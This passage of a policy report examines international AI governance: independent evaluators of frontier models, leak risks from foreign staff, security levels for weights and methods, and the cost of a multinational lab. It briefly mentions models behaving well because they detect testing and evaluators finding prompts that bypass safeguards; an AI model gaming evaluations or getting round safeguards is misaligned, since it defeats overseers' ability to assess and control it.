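Neither company appears to have announced a nationality rule for embedded evaluators. Faculty and Apollo, the organisations they picked, both started in London. Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it would open a Washington office in June, mainly for policy work with the US government. A foreign organisation can evidently be an assessor, but this doesn't mean that all of its employees can open every file.

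OpenAI wants its assessors to use a secure environment on its premises, so a British member of Apollo's team would need permission to work in the United States and might also need an export licence under the deemed-export rule. At Anthropic in late June, even a trusted partner's foreign employee needed an export licence to use Fable 5, though not to use Mythos 5.

None of the organisations the two companies have named is a foreign government's institute, so governments such as Britain's or Japan's will see only what the assessors publish, with redactions. A government that wanted more could ask a developer to admit its own evaluators, but only if the White House did not object.

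### Should builders judge their own models?

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it in 1974, after critics complained that it was too lenient with the industry. A multinational laboratory that built and evaluated frontier models would have a worse conflict of interest, because it would be judging its own product. An evaluator who reported a serious flaw would be asking managers to wait for a return on years of work, and member governments to wait for the economic benefits they had promised voters.

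Private evaluators can have the same problem without building anything. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic will still fund Accenture's work directly, but it is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

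The usual reply, which has considerable merit, is that people who have never built a frontier model don't know where to look. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the exact test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks they become less accurate as systems grow more complex. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. To check for this, evaluators may have to examine how the company trained the model, retrain a copy or inspect its internal workings, which all require skills that people mostly learn at AI companies.

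But this is an argument for giving evaluators access and hiring people who have built models, not for having the same managers run both jobs. An institute can recruit former developers, buy enough chips to train small models and send its staff to sit with a training team, while someone else pays their salaries and decides their promotions. The harder problem is that the same few people are qualified for both jobs. An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI next year may soften a report about it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and a cooling-off period, which help, but a long cooling-off period will also deter some of the best candidates.

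Separation would also cause problems in a multinational laboratory, because safety researchers who can't talk to the engineers until a model is finished will find its faults when fixing them is most expensive. The laboratory should therefore have its own safety staff, but outsiders should make the final decision on whether its results are good enough. The linked national institutes could provide those outsiders, so they would be useful even if governments built a central laboratory. This would work only if the founding agreement guaranteed them access and let them publish unwelcome findings without a vote by the members who had paid for the model.

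### Inspectors, shareholders or a halt

Some proposals would give other countries influence over AI without either a joint laboratory or a network of testers.

Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October 2026 for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. Developers would at first keep frontier models cut off from outside networks. The obvious precedent is the IAEA, which inspects nuclear material held by others and does not build reactors. An AI inspectorate could hire staff from many countries and send them on short visits to developers, so it would need far fewer secrets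 than a laboratory. But states would have to agree to let the inspectors in. Models would also be harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because a copy of a model may leave no trace. An inspectorate would probably have to begin with chips, data centres and incident reports.

Governments could also buy shares in the companies, though this would protect a country's income from AI much better than its access to AI. State investors from Singapore and Qatar already hold stakes in Anthropic. A large shareholder gets a share of the profits and perhaps some influence over management, without having to hire engineers. But the leading developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. At $1 trillion, a 5% stake would cost $50 billion, more than the three-year budget proposed for the European "CERN for AI", and other shareholders could still easily outvote the buyer. American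 officials can also review foreign investments that come with a board seat or access to sensitive technology, and the June order on Anthropic's models made no exception for its shareholders' governments.

The most drastic option is to stop developing more advanced models. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. A halt would remove the need to guard a new generation of weights or decide which foreigners could work on them. Institutes would still have plenty to do, since existing models would remain in use and somebody would have to check for secret training runs. Governments would also have to give up, for an unknown time, the medicines, growth and military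 advantages they expect from better models, which is a lot to ask of Washington and Beijing. If only some countries signed, the others would be left doing the most advanced work.

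## Whether foreign staff can work on frontier models without leaks

Most of the proposed bodies would have to show foreign staff something that a company or government wants to keep secret, such as model weights, training methods, or the discovery that a model can do something dangerous. Each of these leaks differently, so a control that protects one may do little for the others.

### Weights, methods and dangerous findings

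Model weights are bulky, so a laboratory can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from its servers. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to send out a copy, which gives security staff some time to notice. The laboratory can also keep the weights on a few guarded machines and require two people to approve access. Anthropic announced both traffic limits and access controls in May 2025, though it said they were not designed to stop the most determined state attackers.

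Training methods are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers could protect techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a new way to clean data. These exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some fit into a few sentences. Experts at the researchers' workshop said that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call. An engineer who leaves a laboratory will still remember how the training worked, even after the laboratory closes her account.

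Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model immediately, while someone who steals a training method can use it to improve every model they train afterwards, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to do so. A government without a large computing cluster would therefore gain little directly from what its seconded staff remembered, though it could pass their knowledge to a country that had one.

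Evaluators also learn things that are dangerous in themselves. An evaluator might find a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, or watch the model discover an unknown flaw in widely used software. She can remember a prompt as easily as a training method, so controls on copying don't help much. The best protection is often to fix the flaw before many people hear about it. But nobody can patch a method for making a pathogen, so the laboratory has to limit who sees the results of biological tests, and perhaps divide the work so that few people see all of it.

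### RAND's security levels and current practice

The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gave developers a common scale for protecting model weights. It grouped attackers by their people, money and time, and matched each group with a security level. Each level adds to the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to training methods.

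| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of what it adds to protect methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects attacks on important computers |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
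| 3 | Criminal group or dishonest employee | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider's access | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, checks on leaving the building |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff, no remote work, on-site living quarters |

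A dishonest employee acting alone is a level 3 threat. A secondee sent by a government to spy has the support of an intelligence agency, so a laboratory that accepts governments' nominees should probably plan for level 4. At that level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, because planted staff are hard to detect and compartments at least limit what each of them can learn.

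The scale is a useful planning tool, but it is based more on expert judgement than on counts of actual thefts. The twenty specialists in the 2026 study were most worried about human sources, including employees who accidentally give something away in conversation. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the harm to research. Scientists who must live on site and can't travel to conferences may prefer to work elsewhere, and these restrictions will be especially hard on foreign scientists whose families are abroad.

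Developers are still working out what level 5 requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. In a multinational laboratory, most of that help would come from the host country's security agencies, and the other members might reasonably wonder whether those agencies were also watching them.

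Current practice seems uneven, though companies disclose few details. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. That would fail even level 2 of the 2024 scale, which requires developers to keep weights on servers. Companies are more careful with outsiders. OpenAI said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it gave third parties access through an interface to keep control of the weights and source code. OpenAI's embedded assessors now see more than that. AISI relies more on vetting its staff, since the developers hold most of the models it tests.

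### Four scientists with different access

An international body that hosts foreign scientists can reduce the damage any one person could do by giving each person access only to what their job requires.

| Role | What she can use | What she can't reach | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting theorist | Published research, open models and selected seminars | Internal code and unreleased models | Hints from colleagues about which methods work |
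| Evaluator with a query interface | An unreleased model, through a limited number of recorded questions | Weights and training code | Dangerous answers, ways round safeguards, or enough answers to train an imitation |
| Evaluator with weight access | Approved tools that examine or retrain the model on isolated machines | The internet, removable drives and most training records | Parts of the design that the weights reveal, or a copy if she defeats the controls |
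| Training engineer | Code, data and results for her part of the training | Other teams' work and bulk copies of the weights | Whatever she remembers about her part |

The theorist needs little more access than a university visitor does, and the laboratory can screen her accordingly. The evaluators need closer supervision, but they do most of their work on computers that can record it. For example, the evaluator with weight access could submit an experiment, wait for a colleague to approve it and receive only the results, without handling the weight files.

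A training engineer's access is hard to restrict. The laboratory can keep her away from other teams' files, but she can't improve a training method without understanding it. If each team sees too little of the work, nobody can work out why a change in the data has made the model worse. Tiered access is therefore much better suited to a body that tests models than to one that builds them.

AI tools can also bypass the access tiers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal information about files its user isn't allowed to open. The assistant needs the same access limits as the person using it.

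Members would also have to agree on what counts as a leak. If Korea pays an evaluator's salary for two years, it might consider a test method she learned a fair return, while the company whose model she tested might consider it a trade secret. Before she starts, the secondment agreement should list what she may take home.

### The British Mission and Klaus Fuchs

The best-known case of foreign staff in a secret laboratory is the British Mission to the Manhattan Project. In 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Britain shared the findings with the United States. The American project soon overtook the British one, and by early 1943 American officials had cut back what they told the British. Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement that August, and Britain then sent scientists led by James Chadwick. About two dozen worked at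 Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, and others worked on separating uranium in Berkeley and New York.

The British group at Los Alamos was small but did important work. James Tuck helped introduce explosive lenses, which shaped the shock wave that compressed the plutonium. Rudolf Peierls led a group that calculated how this implosion would behave. Otto Frisch ran experiments on how much material would sustain a chain reaction, and William Penney studied the effects of the blast. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, later called the British mission's help essential to the division's work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the British contribution helpful but not vital.

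The mission also included Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis and become a British subject in 1942. He had been passing British atomic research to Soviet intelligence since 1941. He came to New York in late 1943 and moved to Los Alamos the following August. Groves accepted British assurances about the mission's members instead of investigating them himself. MI5, Britain's security service, had an old report that Fuchs was a communist but had cleared him. In 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two.

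Tighter control of documents would probably not have stopped Fuchs, because he worked on the central problems and wrote some of the secret papers himself. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let scientists discuss their work across groups because he thought strict compartments would slow them down. Two Americans there, the young physicist Theodore Hall and the army machinist David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union. Excluding foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, the most damaging known spy, but not Hall or Greenglass.

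The United States ended atomic cooperation with Britain before Fuchs was caught. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 to continue it after the war, but Roosevelt died the next April, and few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreements. In early 1946 British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given the Soviet Union secrets from the joint atomic project in Canada. His case strengthened the argument for secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed that August, stopped the United States from sharing atomic weapons data even with Britain, whose scientists had helped produce it.

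Congress closed the American files to Britain, but William Penney and other British scientists had already taken much of the knowledge home. Britain built its own bomb partly from what they remembered, and tested it in October 1952. Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, while the two governments were discussing closer cooperation, and his arrest helped end those talks. The governments did not resume close cooperation on nuclear weapons until 1958.

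Groves's reliance on his ally's vetting is the most worrying part for an AI laboratory. Secondments would be easier if countries recognised each other's clearances, but the host would repeat his mistake unless it could see the evidence behind a clearance and ask its own questions. Fuchs's case also shows that a check for loyalty to the home government isn't enough, because he was spying for a third country.

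### Thefts from AI companies

The main AI prosecution so far involved a company employee, not a seconded scientist. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account for about a year. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

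A few months after the copying began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either company. They also said that while he was promoting his own company in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he were in the office.

In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that many of Google's employees and contractors could open the documents he was accused of stealing, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). If the lawyers were right, Google had shared some of its secrets more widely than it needed to.

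Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Linwei Ding's espionage convictions in August but upheld his theft convictions. The judge found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, the evidence suggested Ding later came to want to make money from that government. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but the judge thought this too low for such a serious theft. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google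 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The deemed-export rule would not have stopped Ding, because it doesn't count permanent residents as foreign. Google had a better chance of catching him through monitoring, since he uploaded files for a year, had an undeclared second job and appeared to use his badge in California while he was in China.

Companies also lose secrets to domestic rivals, with no foreign government involved. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer on Google's self-driving cars, left to start a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month sentence in 2020, but President Trump later pardoned him.

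### Nationality, role and access

There are good reasons to think that a scientist's nationality gives some indication of the risk that she will leak secrets. Her home government can threaten her relatives there, offer her a career or shelter her from prosecution. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours immigration, counted people identified as spying on the United States between 1990 and 2019 and found about 60% were foreign-born, several times their share of the population.

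That comparison is misleading for AI, because a much larger share of AI researchers are foreign-born. The research group MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so almost two-thirds had taken it outside the United States. If about 60% of AI thieves were foreign-born too, theft would be no more common among foreign-born researchers than among the rest. Neither figure is precise enough to prove this, because a first degree isn't the same as citizenship and most of the spies in Cato's count had nothing to do with AI.

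Prosecutions are also a biased sample, because investigators find more offences in the groups they watch most closely. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after complaints that it was unfair to researchers with ties to China.

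Even if foreign staff were more likely to steal a model's weights, limiting access to the weights could matter more than excluding foreign staff. Suppose a laboratory has 400 domestic and 600 foreign staff, and that 1 in 1,000 of the domestic staff and 3 in 1,000 of the foreign staff would steal the weights if they could.

| Policy | Expected number of thieves with access |
|---|---|
| Everyone can reach the weights | 2.2 |
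| Remove all foreign staff, and give everyone else access | 0.4 |
| Keep everyone, but give access to 50 people in the same proportions | 0.11 |
| Keep everyone, but give access to 50 domestic staff | 0.05 |

These rates are invented, but they show why restricting access is the better first step. Limiting access to 50 people cuts the risk by a factor of 20 and lets the laboratory keep all its staff. Choosing only domestic staff for the 50 posts then cuts the remaining risk by about half, which might be worth doing for the weights. It would be much harder for training methods, because much of the research staff has to know them.

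Excluding foreigners would also be difficult. The Commerce Department partly exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from its June 2026 order after two weeks. A multinational body would find such a rule even harder to apply, since its members join partly to place their own scientists there. The body would do better to vet individuals and treat citizenship as one piece of information.

### What rivals could study together

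Preventing leaks would be harder for a body with Chinese members, because some member governments would expect the others to spy. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses which research such governments could safely share, judging each area by four risks. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

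| Area | Example | Main concerns | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a developer has used | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and a partner might hide a backdoor | Better suited |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | Governments might push standards that favour their own companies | Better suited |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | Partners could use the cluster for dangerous work or tamper with it | More difficult |
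| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking skills | Tests can reveal national secrets and ways to get more out of a model | More difficult |

Joint work on verification carries relatively little risk of leaks because the partners can agree beforehand on exactly what an inspector may see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Work on protocols also carries little risk because they mostly record common knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

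Evaluations are riskier because good testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and their techniques can also help a rival's developers. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks. But the risk varies widely within each area. Rivals could test models for bias or false statements without revealing much, and could share general testing software. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise governments to avoid the two harder areas altogether.

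The paper carefully argues where leaks could happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do, and it leaves the benefits of each area for later research. Those benefits matter because evaluations may be worth more risk than protocols. Allies could also accept risks that rivals couldn't, so the ranking shouldn't stop Britain and the United States from testing models together. The ranking is most useful for deciding where a new member should start. A Chinese scientist could work on incident reporting or methods for checking computing use long before the other members were ready to discuss giving her access to an unreleased model.

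### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Nobody appears to have published leak rates for AI staff by role, access and nationality. Developers and national institutes could give such records to a trusted third party, with names removed. The records would need to include the size of each group and how closely the employer monitored it, because counts of known leaks alone don't show which group is more likely to leak. If foreign staff leaked more often than domestic staff with the same job and access, the case for nationality rules would be much stronger. If the rates were similar, laboratories should drop those rules and spend the money on access controls.

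Leaks are rare, so it would take years to establish whether foreign staff leak more often than domestic staff. To distinguish reliably between 1 leak per 1,000 staff a year and 3 per 1,000, a study would need roughly 8,000 person-years of records for each group. A laboratory with 3,000 staff, half of them foreign, would need more than five years to collect these records, which would still omit undetected leaks.

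Governments could learn sooner whether the controls work if a laboratory hired testers to play the four roles and try to take out a harmless file the size of a set of weights, a short description of a made-up training method, and a fake dangerous finding. The laboratory could also give each team a slightly different version of a document and see which version leaked, a method Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at level 4. If the testers could rarely remove the large file but usually got the training method out, the members could let foreign evaluators work with the weights and be much more careful about whom they hired to train the next model.

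## Whether a multinational body could reach the frontier in time

Perfect security would be of little use to a laboratory whose models were years out of date. To reach the frontier, a new body needs to assemble chips, money and experienced people before the leading companies pull further ahead. A joint project that included the American developers would start with most of what it needed, unlike a laboratory that mid-sized economies built without them.

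### Chips

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In October 2025 Epoch's data showed the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit.

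The shares are probably more reliable than the totals, because Epoch's data seems to leave out many sites. Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024, according to the International Center for Future Generations, though some would have been less powerful than an H100.

By a rough calculation, a laboratory with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence...* (2025) gives that figure as Epoch's largest published estimate for a training run as of September 2025. Each H100 is capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. If they achieve 40% of that speed, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and finish the run in 12.5 million seconds.

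After those five months the laboratory would have matched the scale of a 2025 model. It would also need chips for experiments, failed runs and serving users. If these took up half the chips, the run would last 290 days. Meanwhile, frontier training runs keep growing. In 2024 the International Center for Future Generations thought that a cluster planned for 2028 to 2030 could train models with 10²⁹ operations or more. A run of 10²⁹ operations would take the same 100,000 chips 79 years. Developers may never attempt a run that large, but a laboratory that planned only for the 2025 scale would have too little computing power to reach the frontier.

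Europe's public sites are either smaller than this or not yet built. The chip numbers below come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the terms on which companies can bid to build the AI gigafactories. The training times assume that one laboratory has exclusive use of the whole site.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, the German supercomputer already in use | About 24,000 | 603 days |
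| Medium gigafactory, first phase | At least 25,000 | 579 days |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | At least 40,000 | 362 days |
| Medium gigafactory, full size | At least 75,000 | 193 days |
| Large gigafactory, full size | At least 100,000 | 145 days |

### The gigafactories so far

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027. That timetable is no longer realistic, because EuroHPC opened the competition only in July 2026 and made expansion to full size depend on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed on.

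Companies originally had until 12 November to bid. Three weeks before that date, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that nobody had bid. That alone proves little, since bidders often wait until the last moment. But EuroHPC then moved the deadline to 3 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that governments needed time to finish their national budget procedures. In late November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the large sites again, to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

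Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) that the Commission had expected four or five participants and received 77 proposals for AI gigafactories. Turning them into financed bids has been harder. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports industry doubts that enough companies will rent computing power to train their own models. Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have reportedly left one German consortium, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*.

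Winning bidders will have up to 18 months to start operating. If EuroHPC signs contracts in the first half of 2027, the first machines could start as late as the end of 2028. Once the next EU budget provides the money, operators will have up to another year to reach full size, so a site with 100,000 chips seems unlikely before 2029. The American company xAI started using a cluster of that size in 2024.

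Even then, a joint laboratory would only be a customer, because private consortia will run the sites and the EU and national governments will buy a share of the computing time. Operators must try to give governments one undivided block of chips for a very large training run, but only "on a best-efforts basis". If the laboratory could use a third of a 40,000-chip site, its 2025-scale run would take about three years. British or Canadian partners could also need approval from a public oversight body, which is required for organisations from outside the EU where their access raises security concerns.

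### What a frontier programme costs

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading training run and the leading computer cluster for each year to 2028.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 model cost $480 million, not counting staff, and that the hardware for the cluster behind Grok 3 cost $3 billion. Abecassis and colleagues based their projections on these estimates, multiplying the training cost by 2.4 each year and the hardware cost by 1.9, the growth rates that earlier studies found. They repeat Epoch's warning that the method has significant limitations. They also cite much higher forecasts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected training runs costing $5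 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028.

Whether the European "CERN for AI" is affordable depends on which forecast is used. Its proposed €30–35 billion over three years would buy the leading cluster of 2028 under the projections in the table, with several billion left for staff and electricity, but only a small part of that cluster under Aschenbrenner's forecast. The forecast prices are for a single run or cluster, and leading companies may pay for several in a year.

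Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending for the year at $725 billion. At that rate they would spend the laboratory's three-year budget in about three weeks. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because much of their money goes on data centres that serve paying customers rather than on training. But those customers also help pay for the next cluster. A public laboratory without many customers would have to ask its member governments for more money each time the frontier moved.

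Governments have committed far less than any of these plans require. EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion. The EU has set aside €1 billion for the first phase, with €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. Participating countries must at least match this. The EU may add up to €4 billion, depending on its next budget. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the Commission has cut its planned public funding from €20 billion to €10 billion. The European Future AI Lab's starting budget would pay for about two training runs as expensive as Grok 4's if it spent nothing on staff.

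### Who would come

Money and chips don't guarantee a good model. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. They are optimistic that the partnership could recruit such researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. They argue that a well-funded project might "call home" a large proportion of leading researchers, or even a majority.

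The claim is based on Google Scholar's list of the 100 most-cited researchers under the label "machine learning" on 25 October 2025. The 87 include anyone who qualified by either birthplace or workplace. They include a Frenchman who has spent 20 years in California, whom the laboratory would have to persuade to move, and an American professor in Toronto, who already lives in a likely member country. A British researcher in Google DeepMind's London office would also count, although he works for an American company, as would an Iranian at Stanford, whose home country is unlikely to join.

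Abecassis and colleagues don't say how many of the 87 researchers work in the United States. If 57 do, and one in five would accept an offer, the laboratory would gain about 11, which would be an excellent start but far from a majority. Citations are also a poor guide to whom the laboratory needs most, because they favour older work and because an engineer who can keep 100,000 chips running for five months may publish nothing.

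The International Center for Future Generations reported in 2024 that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still worked there, while more than 13% had left for the United States. Europe therefore has many researchers it could hire without bringing anyone back from abroad. But the Center thinks the losses are probably worse among the best researchers, to whom companies such as Google DeepMind have offered millions of dollars in equity.

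None of this measures how people would respond to a good offer from a public laboratory. Governments could find out cheaply before ordering any chips by appointing a director and asking 50 named researchers to sign letters agreeing to join if the money and computers arrived. Pay need not be the main obstacle. Two hundred people at $3 million a year would cost $600 million, about a tenth of the projected price of a leading cluster in 2026, though a minister might find those salaries harder to defend in parliament than the spending on chips.

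### ITER and faster projects

Critics of joint laboratories often point to the fusion project ITER. Its first plasma, the first test with the hot gas in which fusion happens, slipped from 2016 to 2019, then to 2020 and then to 2025, according to a timeline in Physics World. A new plan in 2024 set the start of research for 2034, with a more complete machine, and moved the first use of the reactor's intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, from 2035 to 2039. TechSpot reported that the cost had grown from around $5 billion to more than $22 billion before the 2024 plan added about 5 billion more.

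International politics explains only part of this. In a presentation of the new plan, ITER blamed late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". The machine is also the first of its kind. ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2024), pointed out in *The ITER Project* that it is nearly ten times larger by volume and weight than the biggest existing reactor of its type.

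But the way members contribute made the late deliveries and quality problems harder to fix. Europe bears almost half of the construction costs and the six other members split the rest equally, according to ITER (2026). Members provide most of their share as finished parts. Governments wanted their own industries to learn the technology, so they divided some components between countries. Europe and South Korea, for example, each make sections of the same vacuum vessel. When a section arrives late or the wrong shape, ITER's managers can't simply cancel the order and switch suppliers, because a member's national agency holds the contract. In-kind contributions also make ITER's total cost hard to estimate, according to IFPiLM, a Polish fusion institute.

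Other multinational projects have moved much faster.

| Project | Founding agreement to first use | Who bought or made the parts | Effect of national work shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's Proton Synchrotron | 1954 to 1959 | CERN, mostly with members' cash | Small, because one team designed the machine and chose the suppliers |
| Airbus A300 | 1969 to first flight in 1972 | National manufacturers | Manageable, because each made large sections for one assembly line |
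| Human Genome Project | 1990 to 2003, two years early | National research centres | Small, because each centre could work on its own stretch of DNA |
| ITER | 2006 to 2034, as now planned | Mostly members' national agencies | Large, because parts from different countries must fit together exactly |

Intelsat, which let an American company manage the work, launched its first satellite within a year of its founding. So countries can share a project without slowing it down if one manager controls the money, or if each country's part fits easily with the others. The Airbus A380, by contrast, reached customers about two years late because German and French factories used different versions of the same design software and the wiring didn't fit.

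AI development contains both kinds of work. Countries could divide up data collection, tests in their own languages and small experiments, much as the genome centres divided up DNA. A large training run is more like ITER's vacuum vessel, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. This is another reason for members to pay for the main cluster in cash and let one director buy it.

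The gigafactory programme spreads its chips more widely. EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be in at least seven countries, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The minimum first-phase sizes add up to 220,000 H100 equivalents. That capacity in one place could finish the 2025-scale run in 66 days, but no single site has to reach even a fifth of that capacity. Spreading the sites suits companies across Europe that want to rent computers nearby much better than it suits a laboratory training one very large model.

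Still, an AI cluster should be far quicker to build than a fusion reactor, because the chips are standard products. Suppose governments agreed on a laboratory in January 2027, matched EuroHPC's record of ten months from proposal to operation, then took 18 months to build a cluster of 100,000 H100s and five months to train a model. They would have a model on the scale of 2025's largest in about October 2029. Renting chips could save more than a year. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a way to begin, but they warn that a foreign owner could cut off access or tamper with the work, and the laboratory is meant to end that dependence.

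### Efficient methods and narrower goals

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership wouldn't need to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the best models at lower cost through more efficient design. Progress may also depend less on scale and more on new ideas, for example about how models reason. A public laboratory could test many such ideas in small experiments and save its large runs for the few that worked.

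Developing more efficient training methods is a good strategy for a laboratory with a limited budget, but it probably wouldn't close the gap. Training methods are among the hardest secrets to keep, and a company with ten times as many chips can use the same method once it learns of it. Efficient models also often come after larger ones. The International Center for Future Generations notes that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, was at least 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and seemed about as good, but that OpenAI had to build the larger models first.

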